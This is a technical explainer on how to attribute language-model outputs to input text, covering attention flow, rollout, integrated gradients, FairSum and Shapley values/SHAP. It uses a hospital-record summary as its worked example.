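Attention flow starts from the same weights but treats each one as the capacity of a pipe connecting two nodes, with one node for each word at each layer. A standard algorithm then finds the maximum flow between a chosen upper node and an input word. This is the most that can run between them if no pipe carries more than its capacity and everything that enters a node in between also leaves it.

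In the example, a flow of 0.6 can run between the final vector for "reaction" and the input word "reaction" through the word's own position, since the narrower of the two pipes has capacity 0.6. Another 0.3 can run through the position of "Penicillin", for a total of 0.9. For the input word "Penicillin", the same two routes carry 0.4 and 0.3, for a total of 0.7. The two totals add up to 1.6, more than the 1.0 that the pipes at the final vector can carry, because each is calculated separately and uses the network's full capacity. The scores are therefore not shares of a whole.

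In attention flow, a path's capacity is its smallest attention weight, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the path. Over six layers with a weight of 0.5 at every step, a path counts for 0.5 in flow and 0.016 in rollout. Flow therefore scores long, indirect paths higher than rollout does, and it tends to spread the scores over a group of words rather than concentrate them on one.

Both algorithms did much better than raw attention in the upper layers of the verb model. In the last layer, the correlation with the masking test was 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow, against 0.29 for raw attention. The correlation with gradients was 0.54 for rollout, 0.61 for flow and 0.46 for raw attention. Abnar and Zuidema consider flow the more reliable of the two, partly because it reached 0.70 by the third layer, but raw attention had already reached 0.69 in the first. On a second model, which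 classified the sentiment of film comments, none of the three methods had a correlation with gradients above 0.14 in any layer reported.

Abnar and Zuidema tested only encoders and warned that decoders would favour the first words of a text. This can happen even when attention is spread equally, because every later token can attend to the first ones. Suppose each of three tokens attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens, with residual connections left out. After two layers, rollout for the third token gives 0.61 to the first token, 0.28 to the second and 0.11 to the third. In a decoder-only summarizer, the first tokens usually belong to the instruction, so much of the score could go to the instruction rather than the record.

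*AtMan* (2023), which presents a competing method, tested rollout on a generative model by appending the answer to the prompt and collecting the attention from those last positions. On a question-answering test, rollout located the relevant text with an average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for the paper's own method. The paper did not evaluate attention flow because it took too much computation.

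### Flow in models that write text

*Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) describes how to construct the flow network for a summarizer. In a decoder-only model, connections run from each token only to the same token or later ones. The flow ends at the last vector before the new word, because the model predicts the word from that vector. In an encoder-decoder model, the encoder has its own network, and cross-attention weights connect its final nodes to every layer of the decoder, so the flow runs from a source word through the encoder and then the decoder to the prediction.

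The attention flow for "penicillin" can also end at the earlier summary word "Allergic", which the decoder receives as an ordinary input. Tracing that attribution back to the record would still require a method such as CAGE.

The number of pipes available to a token depends on its position, so Metzger and colleagues divide each result by a factor that corrects for this. They chose the factor so that if every attention weight in the model had the same value c, every token would receive a flow of c, regardless of position. Under plain rollout, the three tokens in the calculation above would not meet this condition.

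The correction did not remove the bias towards the first token. In GPT-2, an early decoder-only model, and DialogPT, a conversational model, the first token received the most flow whatever the text was, so a highlight drawn from these scores would still give it the darkest colour. In one DialogPT example, it received more than twice as much flow as any other token. Metzger and colleagues suggest that DialogPT may have learned this from very short messages on Reddit, but they caution that uneven attention does not prove that the first token has an uneven effect on the output.

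The differences between steps are more informative. GPT-2 continued "My name is John, my profession is" with a phrase containing "doctor", and the flow moved sharply towards "profession" when it predicted "doctor". Each calculation for this sentence took 1.4 to 2.1 seconds on a personal computer, and the time increased as the text grew by a few tokens.

### Is attention flow a Shapley value?

*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) gave attention flow theoretical support. A Shapley value is a player's average contribution to the payoff over all the orders in which the players could join a coalition. Shapley values are the only way to divide a payoff that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions. For example, a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing, and two players who always contribute equally get equal shares. If attention flow met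 these conditions, one calculation would give users what normally takes a huge number of model runs.

The proof takes the input words as players and the total flow through the network as the payoff. It computes a maximum flow once, for the complete network, and calls the amount that leaves word i its outflow, fᵢ. The payoff of a coalition S is the part of this flow that passes through its members. Since words in the same layer have no pipes between them, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue, blocking one leaves the outflow of the others as it was. Adding word i to any coalition therefore always adds fᵢ:

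v(S with i) − v(S) = fᵢ

The Shapley value is an average of marginal contributions, which here all equal fᵢ, so the Shapley value is fᵢ. "Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations" also argues that raw attention weights and rollout cannot be Shapley values.

Metzger and colleagues found a small network in which the argument fails. Two words, say "Rash" from the nurse's note and "reaction" from the physician's, each feed the same node through a pipe of capacity 0.5. The only pipe out of that node also has capacity 0.5, so the maximum total flow is 0.5. A maximum-flow algorithm may send all of it through "Rash", all of it through "reaction", or 0.25 through each. All three solutions are correct, so the resulting highlight could colour the nurse's note, the physician's note or both.

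If "Rash" is blocked and the flow is recomputed, "reaction" can use the whole outlet, so words in the same layer do affect each other. The payoff is 0.5 for either word alone and 0.5 for both together, so whichever word joins first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing. Averaged over both orders, each word has a Shapley value of 0.25, and only one of the possible flows gives that result. The split of 0.5 and 0 gives different scores to two words with identical roles, which violates the fairness condition of symmetry.

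Metzger and colleagues proposed a different game for their own version. They compute a separate maximum flow for each word, and a coalition's payoff is the sum of its members' flows. In the small network, each word then gets 0.5 and their joint payoff is 1.0, twice what the outlet can carry. The scores are Shapley values of this game, but Metzger and colleagues call the correspondence trivial.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) show in *Generalized Attention Flow* that ties like the one in the example are not rare in real models, even though attention weights are seldom exactly equal. The problem arises whenever flow can be rerouted without changing the total. They built each network in two equivalent forms, one with the direction of all the pipes reversed, and ran the same kind of calculation on both. The totals always matched, but the two forms divided the flow differently for every sentence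 and every size of network they tried. Any blend of two maximum flows is also a maximum flow, so there are infinitely many. Since a game has exactly one set of Shapley values, they conclude that the original scores were not well defined.

Their repair makes the choice unique. For a pipe with flow f and capacity u, they subtract a penalty from the total flow:

penalty = −μ [log f + log(u − f)]

The penalty, known as a log barrier, grows without limit as a pipe gets close to empty or full. For any positive μ, exactly one flow best balances a large total against a small penalty, and a very small μ keeps the total close to the true maximum. In the small network, the penalty rules out the lopsided answers because they leave one pipe empty and another full, so each word gets just under 0.25.

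Azarkhalili and Libbrecht then prove that the repaired scores are Shapley values. The proof is valid but establishes very little. Like the original proof, it computes one flow for the whole network and defines a coalition's payoff as the sum of its members' outflows. With a payoff of that kind, any list of numbers is a list of Shapley values. For example, if each word's score is its number of letters and a coalition's payoff is the total number of letters in its words, "Penicillin" always adds 10 and "Rash" always adds 4. These are therefore their Shapley values, and all the fairness conditions hold. Even raw attention weights are Shapley values if the payoff is defined in this way. The claim that they cannot be depends on a different payoff, which counts the attention that a coalition's members give out but not the attention they receive.

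The log barrier therefore makes the highlight reproducible, which is useful in itself. But it does not provide a fair division of the model's output, which is what people usually want from Shapley values. For that, a coalition's payoff would have to be something like the log-probability of "Allergic to penicillin" given only the parts of the record in that coalition. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledged part of this when they wrote that total flow reflects the model's confidence but not whether its prediction is correct. Even the link to confidence is an assumption, since the proof does not connect the amount of flow to any probability.

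Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) still repeat the original claim in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, without mentioning the counterexample. Their own method also builds a payoff from attention weights, but they describe the result as a substitute game, whose scores explain the model only to the extent that the substitute behaves like the model.

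### How well flow identifies important words

The theorems do not show whether flow works in practice. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht compared 14 attribution methods on BERT encoders that classified reviews and news stories. For each method, they masked the highest-scoring 10% of the tokens, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and averaged the drop in the probability of the predicted class. A larger drop means the method had found tokens the prediction depended on.

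A variant of attention flow, tested alongside the plain version, also takes the model's output into account. It multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to that weight, sets negative products to zero, and uses the resulting values as capacities.

| Method | IMDB film reviews | Short film comments | Amazon reviews | Yelp reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
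| Raw attention | 0.329 | 0.348 | 0.353 | 0.383 | 0.301 |
| Rollout | 0.354 | 0.322 | 0.304 | 0.260 | 0.249 |
| Plain attention flow | 0.313 | 0.371 | 0.388 | 0.398 | 0.352 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.350 | 0.401 | 0.434 | 0.409 | 0.393 |
| Gradient-weighted flow | 0.498 | 0.427 | 0.439 | 0.429 | 0.398 |

On the IMDB reviews, plain attention flow came last of 14 methods, behind the raw weights it is meant to improve on. On the other four collections, flow beat raw attention, while rollout did worse than raw attention. Integrated gradients beat plain flow on all five collections. Flow did worse here than would be expected from the verb model, but the comparison is not exact because this benchmark's plain flow uses the averaged attention weights without mixing in the identity matrix.

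Gradient-weighted flow had the best score on every collection except Yelp, where two other methods did better. Its lead over integrated gradients was 0.148 on IMDB but only between 0.005 and 0.026 on the other four. Most of the improvement over plain flow presumably comes from the gradients, which tie the capacities to a particular output.

The benchmark did not include summarizers. One could take the gradient of a summary sentence's log-probability instead of a class score, and the result would at least depend on whether the sentence named "azithromycin" or "doxycycline". But a method that finds the word "boring" in a film review may not find the one line in a long record that names a drug.

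### The size of the network

A long source creates a more basic difficulty. Each layer has a pipe for every pair of tokens, so the number of pipes grows with the square of the length. For a case file of 10,000 tokens and a model with 32 layers, there are up to

10,000 × 10,000 × 32 = 3.2 billion pipes

or about half as many in a decoder-only model. Storing one four-byte number for each of the 3.2 billion takes 12.8 gigabytes before the calculation starts.

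According to Abnar and Zuidema, the computation needed is proportional to d × n² for rollout and d² × n⁴ for flow, where d is the number of layers and n the number of tokens. For this file, the first expression comes to 3.2 billion, which a modern computer handles easily, and the second to about 10¹⁹. Newer flow algorithms are far faster, and the running time of the best grows almost in proportion to the number of pipes. Even so, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht say that flow takes significant computation for long inputs and that such calculations are generally hard to run in parallel. Their flow calculation took 2.3 seconds for a ten-word sentence, compared with 0.15 seconds for rollout and 2.7 for integrated gradients.

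These figures are for one output token. A 200-token summary needs a new calculation for each token. Computing a separate flow for every source token takes 10,000 calculations per summary token, or two million for the whole summary.

Metzger and colleagues suggest shrinking the network by merging tokens and by skipping or averaging layers. If the 10,000 tokens form 400 sentences, merging each sentence into one node leaves 400 × 400 × 32, or about 5 million, pipes. This still gives sentence scores, which are enough for highlighting. But merging averages the weights, so hundreds of weak links may hide a strong one between two drug names. Nobody appears to have tested how much this matters for summaries. These problems don't arise for a record as short as the four-line example.

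### What the weights leave out

Even a perfect calculation on these flow networks would describe only part of the model, because they leave out the size of the value vectors. A token's contribution to the mixture depends on both its attention weight and the length of its value vector. A weight of 0.6 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.06, while a weight of 0.1 on one of length 2 contributes 0.2, more than three times as much. Flow would rank the first token higher. *Order in the Court* lists work by Kobayashi and colleagues that takes the size of these vectors into account.

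After attention, each layer passes every vector through a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. This may be where a combination of "rash" and "penicillin" turns into something like "allergic". Metzger and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it leaves out the feed-forward networks, although they believe attention is the largest single factor in the prediction.

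Attention weights are never negative either. If the record also said that the patient had since taken penicillin without trouble, that line should make the word "Allergic" less likely. Plain attention flow could only give the line a positive score, so a clinician would see it in the same colour as the lines that support the allergy.

An example from Metzger and colleagues shows how far attention flow scores can be from the cause of a prediction. A sentiment classifier rated "John is a good killer" as negative, with a probability of 0.89. Adding a smiling emoji at the end reduced that to 0.10 and made "positive" the most likely rating. Yet the flow was still highest for "killer", and the emoji received little. They found some heads that gave the emoji the maximum score only when they looked at the heads one by one. A gradient of the "positive" rating would at least have passed through the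 value vectors and feed-forward networks, and could have had either sign.

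## Integrated gradients

The simplest way to turn gradients into scores is to multiply each number in the input by its gradient. This method, called gradient times input, takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. For a model that is a weighted sum of its inputs, the method gives each input's exact contribution.

A neural network's output tends to level off as evidence accumulates. Once the hospital record has made "penicillin" nearly certain as the next word, slightly more evidence hardly changes its probability. The gradients are then close to zero, and so are the gradient-based scores of the words that made "penicillin" nearly certain. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives x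 a score of zero, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. The paper's remedy, integrated gradients, also measures the gradient between x = 0 and x = 2, including where the function is still rising.

### From the baseline to the input

The calculation starts from a baseline b, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black picture for an image model. It follows a straight line from b to the real input x and stops at m evenly spaced points. At each point, one pass forward and one back give the slope for every input number. The score of input number i is its average slope, multiplied by the distance it has moved:

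scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × (1/m) Σₖ₌₁…ₘ [∂F/∂xᵢ at the point b + (k/m)(x − b)]

As m grows, the average approaches an integral, which gives the method its name. With a single step and a baseline of zero, the formula reduces to gradient times input.

The scores add up to the change in the output between the baseline and the input, a property called completeness:

Σᵢ scoreᵢ = F(x) − F(b)

This holds exactly for the integral and approximately for the sum, so it can be used to check the approximation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, and they advise adding steps if the total is further off. Unlike attention weights, integrated gradients is also guaranteed to give the same scores for two networks that produce the same output for every input, even if the networks are built differently. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property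 implementation invariance.

Economists already knew the calculation behind integrated gradients as the Aumann-Shapley method, which divides the cost of a project among the people it serves. The method raises everyone's demand proportionally from zero to the full amount and charges each person for the extra cost their demand causes as it rises. The ordinary Shapley value instead adds people one at a time, each at full demand.

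The 2017 paper also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. It gives four sets of conditions that each single out integrated gradients within a class of methods. One set combines completeness with three other conditions, including that an input the function ignores must get zero attribution. Such theorems determine how to divide the change in output once somebody has chosen a baseline, but not which baseline to choose.

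### Two entries that state the same fact

Lines A and B of the hospital record both report the reaction to penicillin. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 if the line is present and 0 if it is absent, and suppose that the model's confidence in the allergy is

f = min(x₁ + x₂, 1)

Either line alone brings f to 1. With both present, f is flat, so both gradients are zero and gradient times input assigns no credit to either line. Masking one line at a time also assigns them no credit, because f stays at 1 as long as the other line remains.

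Integrated gradients starts from (0, 0) and raises both inputs together. Until each reaches 0.5, f grows with a slope of 1 for each line. After that, f stays at 1 and both slopes are zero. The average slope for each line is therefore 0.5, and because each input moves a distance of 1, each line gets a score of 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, which is the change in f. With only 5 steps, the sum would give 0.4 per line, or 0.8 in total, and the shortfall would show up in the completeness check. With 25 steps, the total is 0.96.

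The Shapley value is also 0.5 for each line here, but the two methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues take the function min(x₁, x₂) with the input (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0). On the straight path from the baseline to the input, x₁ is always the smaller number, so it alone determines the output and gets the whole score of 1. Shapley's method gives each input 0.5, because raising either one alone leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it "somewhat subjective" which result is better. Likewise, if a statement in a summary needs two facts and the record gives one of them more strongly than necessary, integrated gradients may leave that fact uncoloured, although the model could not have written the statement without it.

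### Scoring a summary sentence

Words are not numbers that one can raise gradually, but their vectors are. To explain a summary sentence, the software takes the vectors of the source tokens as the input and the log-probability of the sentence as the target score, with the sentence itself held fixed by teacher forcing. The formula gives a score for every number in every vector. Adding these up over the dimensions of a vector gives one score per token, and adding up the tokens gives one score per line, so completeness survives at every stage:

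sum of all line scores = log p(sentence | source) − log p(sentence | baseline)

Suppose the model gives "went home on azithromycin" a probability of 0.3 with the record and 0.0001 with an empty one. The line scores add up to ln(0.3/0.0001), or about 8. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is near zero, so that the scores divide up the output itself. That advice suits probabilities but not log-probabilities, where zero means certainty. Scores for a log-probability always divide up the difference between its value with the record and its value with the baseline, so a user needs to know both values.

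*Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* (Xu and Durrett, 2021) compares what BART summarizers predicted with and without the news article. In a summary about the London mayoral election, the model gave "Khan" a probability of 0.99 after "Sadiq" with or without the article. For "Cameron" after "David", the probability was 0.99 with the article and 0.01 without it. If the baseline acts like a missing article, the integrated gradients scores of the source words sum to ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.6 for "Cameron" and to zero for "Khan". Individual scores for "Khan" could still be large, with positive and negative ones cancelling out, so a highlight that shows only relative strength might colour the article even though the model did not need it to predict the word. On one news collection, 17.6% of the words were predictable without the article in this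 way.

Xu and Durrett applied integrated gradients to the summary words that did depend on the article, one token at a time, with a baseline made entirely of mask tokens. Integrated gradients performed best overall among the methods they compared, though gradient times input came close. They ranked sentences by the average score of their words, so the sentence scores do not satisfy completeness.

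They also advise attributing to the source only, because the most recent summary words always matter and tend to obscure the rest. With integrated gradients, this means keeping the summary so far at its real values along the whole path. In a decoder-only model, the instruction can stay fixed too. The scores then leave out any influence the source had on the sentence through earlier summary words, which CAGE is meant to recover.

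A negative score means that, on balance, moving from the baseline to the real words made the sentence less likely. For example, a line about later taking penicillin without trouble could score negatively for "Allergic". But negative scores do not always indicate contradictory evidence. Lines A and B explain why the doctor chose azithromycin, yet they might score negatively for "went home on azithromycin" because they mention penicillin, another word that could follow "went home on". A case that is harder to explain comes from Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, where integrated gradients gave "this" and "movie" moderately negative scores for the positive rating of the review "This movie was absolutely amazing".

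### What it costs

A common default is 50 steps, so a summed score for one sentence or a whole summary takes 50 forward-backward passes. A separate attribution for each token of a 200-token summary takes 200 × 50 = 10,000 forward-backward passes.

The extra passes are often unnecessary. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so with the same baseline and steps, the 50 passes give exactly the same scores as adding up the 200 separate attributions. Computing the attributions separately makes sense only if someone wants to click on individual words or trace influence through the summary so far.

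But fifty steps may not be enough. Sundararajan and colleagues explained a translation system one output token at a time and needed 100 to 1,000 steps per token because the network was highly nonlinear. At that rate, a 200-token summary would take 20,000 to 200,000 passes.

### The choice of baseline

The worked example treated an absent line as 0. Suppose instead that the vector meant to represent a missing line A lies halfway between 0 and the real one, so the baseline is (0.5, 0). The path then reaches the flat part a third of the way along. Line A now scores 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.17 and line B scores 1 × 1/3 = 0.33, although the record and the model have not changed. A baseline that resembles some of the real words lowers those words' scores.

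Most people have used the zero vector as the baseline. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) describes a zero baseline with 20 steps as common in language processing. Sundararajan and colleagues justify this baseline by observing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so the zero vector is the limiting case. They concede that the zero vector does not correspond to any valid text.

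Another possible baseline is the padding token, which software uses to fill texts up to equal length. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, objects that the padding token's vector could lie close to those of meaningful words, and prefers the mask token, which models such as BERT learn to treat as a gap that any word might fill. When Enguehard masked the 20% of words that integrated gradients scored highest in IMDB reviews, the probability that BERT gave to its original rating fell by 0.117 with padding as the baseline and by 0.302 with masks.

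Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, checked how close mask and padding baselines come to a neutral output of zero. For a sequence of 100 tokens, the model's output was 0.07 with masks and 1.12 with padding. For a single token, it was 1.36 with masks and 1.40 with padding.

BART's training also included masks, so they are a reasonable baseline for it, although a text made only of masks is still an unusual input. GPT-style models have no mask token. For these, Enguehard suggests padding, and Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest padding or zero, so users are left with the options that did worse.

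A model could instead learn a baseline during training. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to fill in masked tokens rather than only predict the next one. The model learns to treat the mask as "no information at this position", and they use the mask as the baseline for attributions. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. This approach would help a hospital still choosing a model, but not one that needs to explain its existing summarizer.

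### Points that match no real word

The point halfway between the zero vector and the vector for "Rash" doesn't represent any word. The model was not trained on such points, so its slopes there may have little to do with how it treats real text. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, bend the path so that it stays near actual words. From the current word, their method finds a neighbour in the vocabulary that lies roughly in the direction of the baseline. It adjusts the neighbour's vector so that every number in it lies between the corresponding numbers at the start and end of the path, and then continues from that neighbour. On short comments about films, this cut the average distance from points on the path to the nearest real word from 0.344 to 0.229 for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The method beat ordinary integrated gradients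 in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

Enguehard saw a different problem. Even if every point were a word, moving all the words at once could produce a sentence with another meaning. Sequential integrated gradients leaves the rest of the text intact and moves one word at a time from the mask to its real vector. The table gives results for DistilBERT, again as the fall in the probability of the original rating after masking the top 20% of words:

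| Method | Short film comments, padding baseline | Short film comments, mask baseline | IMDB reviews, padding baseline | IMDB reviews, mask baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.251 | 0.445 | 0.186 | 0.534 |
| Discretized | 0.310 | 0.384 | 0.297 | 0.304 |
| Sequential | 0.466 | 0.473 | 0.585 | 0.564 |

With masks as the baseline, the discretized method loses its lead, which suggests that much of its earlier advantage came from making up for a bad baseline. The sequential method does best throughout, but its formula has a surprising consequence. As Enguehard notes, the scores within one word's vector add up to

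F(text) − F(text with that word masked)

This difference can be measured without gradients by masking the word and running the model once more. Apart from approximation error and a final rescaling, sequential integrated gradients therefore gives the same scores as the old method of masking one word at a time, but takes much more computation. With 10 steps, a source of 10,000 tokens would take 100,000 forward and backward passes, compared with about 10,000 forward passes for plain masking. Like plain masking, it would again give both lines zero in the example with the two record entries, because each is redundant while the other is present. The scores for different words also don't add up to the total change in output.

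Sinha Roy and Kundu tried to repair the discretized path by spacing its points evenly along the straight line before looking for nearby words. They report better results than both older methods on nearly all their measures, but the comparison with ordinary integrated gradients is doubtful. They used the mask baseline for their own method, whereas their figures for ordinary integrated gradients on short film comments come from Sanyal and Ren, who used padding. Masking the words that Sinha Roy and Kundu's method ranked highest lowered DistilBERT's probability by 0.389, less than the 0.445 Enguehard obtained using ordinary integrated gradients with the mask baseline.

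Their measurements of completeness are more useful. On IMDB reviews with BERT, the sum of the scores typically missed the correct total by 110% with Sanyal and Ren's method and by 15% with the evenly spaced version. Both methods satisfy completeness in theory, but at these step counts neither comes near the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. None of the three papers tested a model that writes text.

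### Deep models and a layer-wise variant

In a deep network, the gradient can change abruptly between nearby points, so a gradient taken at one point is noisy. Averaging along the path reduces the noise, and using more steps reduces it further. This makes the total more accurate but doesn't necessarily improve the explanation. When Enguehard increased the number of steps from 50 to 250 on BERT, the error in the total fell from 0.304 to 0.055, but the masking result barely changed, from 0.345 to 0.352.

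In large decoder-only models, integrated gradients is also affected by the attention sink, the pull of the first few tokens already seen with attention flow. Using a zero baseline, *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) found that the method gave most of the influence to those tokens, with scores falling roughly exponentially along the text. In its example, this hid the word "Columbia", which determined the answer. The paper concludes that the method "performs poorly for LLMs", which is a broad conclusion to base on a zero baseline and a path that changes the whole text at once. Holding a summarizer's instruction fixed might keep the sink out of the calculation, but this would need testing.

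Mersha and Kalita combine integrated gradients with attention in a method called CA-LIG. It applies integrated gradients to the vectors at every layer, with a zero baseline and 50 steps, and sums over the dimensions to get a signed score for each token at each layer. It then multiplies these scores by the gradients of the predicted class with respect to the attention weights, averages over heads and adds the identity matrix to account for the residual connections. Finally, it multiplies the layers together as attention rollout does. Unlike rollout's scores, the final scores depend on the predicted class and can be negative. However, because CA-LIG rescales the scores along the way, they no longer add up exactly to the change in output.

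Mersha and Kalita tested CA-LIG on BERT models that classified film reviews and newsgroup posts, on two multilingual models that detected hate speech in Amharic, and on an image classifier. On film reviews, the words it ranked highest overlapped more with those people had marked as reasons than older methods' top words did, which is evidence of plausibility. They ran the faithfulness test, which adds and removes parts of the input, only on images, where CA-LIG also did better than integrated gradients. They did not try it on decoder-based models, so it remains unproven for summarizers. CA-LIG also multiplies the number of passes by the number of layers, so with 50 steps, a 32-layer model would need 1,600 passes for each target score. They recommend the method mainly for offline analysis.

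### Selecting sentences that justify a decision

Integrated gradients can also help write a summary rather than explain one. *Fairness-aware Summarization for Justified Decision-Making* (Keymanesh, Berger-Wolf and colleagues, 2021) presents FairSum, an extractive summarizer for texts in which officials or reviewers justify a decision. It is meant to keep the sentences that support the decision and drop those that reveal a protected attribute such as ethnicity or gender.

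They train one network to predict two things from the text, the decision and the protected attribute. Integrated gradients, with a zero baseline, scores every sentence for both predictions, and a softmax turns each set of scores into shares. The summary keeps each sentence for which this difference is positive:

inclusion score = share for the decision − α × share for the protected attribute

With α = 1, a sentence with a share of 0.10 for the decision and 0.04 for ethnicity is kept, while one with shares of 0.08 and 0.15 is removed, even though it helps predict the decision. A larger α removes more sentences.

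Keymanesh and colleagues applied this to 17,212 food inspection reports from Chicago, with the majority ethnicity of the restaurant's neighbourhood as the protected attribute. A model trained on the summaries predicted the inspection result as well as one trained on the full reports (F1 of 0.83 for both). The summaries still revealed a good deal about ethnicity. A network predicted it with an F1, averaged equally across groups, of 0.38 from the full reports, 0.33 from the summaries and 0.18 without any text.

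The effect was larger on student reviews of 1,344 professors, even though the researchers had already removed names and pronouns. The same measure for guessing the professor's gender fell from 0.69 to 0.58, while the average error in predicting the rating rose only from 0.47 to 0.49 on a five-point scale. FairSum dropped comments on a woman's looks and a remark that a man was "funny, intelligent". In fields where most students are men, the gender measure fell from 0.71 to 0.49.

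FairSum learns from past decisions which sentences count as good reasons, so it depends on those decisions being mostly fair. Keymanesh and colleagues tested this by tampering with the inspection data. When they added irrelevant phrases to half of the reports from majority-Black neighbourhoods, without linking the phrases to the result, FairSum cut the network's score for guessing ethnicity from 0.90 to 0.25. In another test, they changed results to "fail" for 20% of the targeted restaurants and added a legitimate-sounding violation to each report. The score then rose from 0.69 to 0.81, and the rate of wrongly predicted failures rose from 0.62 to 0.64.

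Removing biased sentences can also hide evidence of discrimination from the person affected by the decision. In one hypothetical example from Keymanesh and colleagues, an inspector writes "the kitchen manager does not speak English" in reports on Hispanic restaurants that fail. Dropping the remark keeps it away from any model trained on the summaries. But the researchers also suggest showing such summaries to people to help them understand decisions, and a restaurant owner who suspected discrimination would need to see that sentence.

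## Shapley values and SHAP

Integrated gradients scales up every word of the source at the same rate, along a single path. A Shapley value averages how much adding a given line changes the model's output, over all the orders in which the lines could be added.

Lloyd Shapley published the formula in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture. For a source of n lines, let S be a coalition, meaning the lines that the software keeps while it masks the rest, and let v(S) be its payoff. The score of line i is:

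scoreᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

S runs over every coalition that leaves out line i, and |S| is the number of lines in S. The lines can join in n! orders, and the fraction is the share of those orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

### The hospital record as a game

Suppose a coalition has a payoff of 4 if it contains line A, line B or both, which each report the penicillin reaction, and 1 more if it contains line C, which names the discharge drug. Line D, the kidney test, adds nothing, so the full record has a payoff of 5. The payoff could be the rise in the log-probability of the whole summary compared with an empty record.

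Line A adds 4 if it joins before B and nothing if it joins after B. A joins before B in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is 2. The formula gives the same result. Four coalitions contain neither A nor B: the empty one, with a weight of 6/24, and {C}, {D} and {C, D}, with 2/24 each. A adds 4 to each of them, and their weights add up to one half, which gives 2. By symmetry, B also gets 2. C always adds 1 and D always adds 0, so their Shapley values are 1 and 0.

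The obvious shortcut is leave-one-out, the usual name for masking one line at a time:

| Line | Shapley value | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| A: nurse's note on the rash | 2 | 0 |
| B: physician's note on the reaction | 2 | 0 |
| C: discharge drug | 1 | 1 |
| D: kidney test | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 1 |

Leave-one-out ranks the discharge drug above both allergy entries because, when one entry is removed, the other still supplies the same information. Highlighting based on these scores would make the two allergy lines look as irrelevant as the kidney test.

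Shapley values reduce this problem but don't remove it. If five lines reported the reaction, each would get 4/5 = 0.8, and the discharge drug would again rank first. The five scores would still add up to 4, so a reader could get the correct total by summing them, but someone would first have to identify which lines state the same fact.

### From fair division to SHAP

The fairness conditions that single out Shapley values are:

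- Efficiency: the scores add up to the whole change in payoff, like the completeness of integrated gradients.
- Symmetry: two lines that always add the same amount get the same score.
- Dummy: a line that never adds anything gets zero.
- Additivity: if the payoff is the sum of two payoffs, each line's score is the sum of its scores for the two.

Kumar et al. (2020) consider additivity the weakest of these axioms in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, since the sum of two games often has no particular meaning. The sum does have a meaning for summaries, because a sentence's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. A source line's Shapley value for a summary sentence is therefore the sum of its values for the sentence's tokens.

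According to *shapr* (2025), which presents software for Shapley values, Štrumbelj and Kononenko first used them to explain model predictions in 2010. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the approach its current name, SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations. They observed that six existing methods all explain a prediction with a formula of the same form:

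output ≈ constant + Σᵢ scoreᵢ × [part i is present]

Lundberg and Lee then set three conditions for the scores. The formula must give the model's exact output for the full input, and a part missing from the input must get zero. The third condition, consistency, is that if the model changes so that a part contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is present, its score must not fall. They concluded that only Shapley values meet all three.

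Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found a mistake in that conclusion. Lundberg and Lee had dropped symmetry as redundant, but the theorem needs it. For example, if a model outputs 1 only when three facts are all present, adding the facts in one fixed order gives the last fact the whole score. This method meets the three conditions, but the Shapley values are 1/3 each. The theorem holds once symmetry is put back, so the mistake does not affect the scores that SHAP software computes.

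### Approximations

Four lines have 2⁴ = 16 coalitions, but 40 sentences have 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that scored a thousand masked records per second would need about 35 years to score them all. All practical methods therefore estimate Shapley values or redefine the cooperative game.

Permutation sampling shuffles the lines at random, adds them one by one and measures what each adds. The empty and full records are the same in every shuffle, so 100 shuffles of 40 sentences take 100 × 39 + 2 = 3,902 runs. Within each shuffle the contributions add up to the full payoff, so the estimates always have the right total, but how they divide it among the lines is less certain. In the four-line record, line A adds either 4 or 0, with equal chances. Its estimated score has a standard error of 0.2 after 100 shuffles, and after only one shuffle either A or B gets the full payoff.

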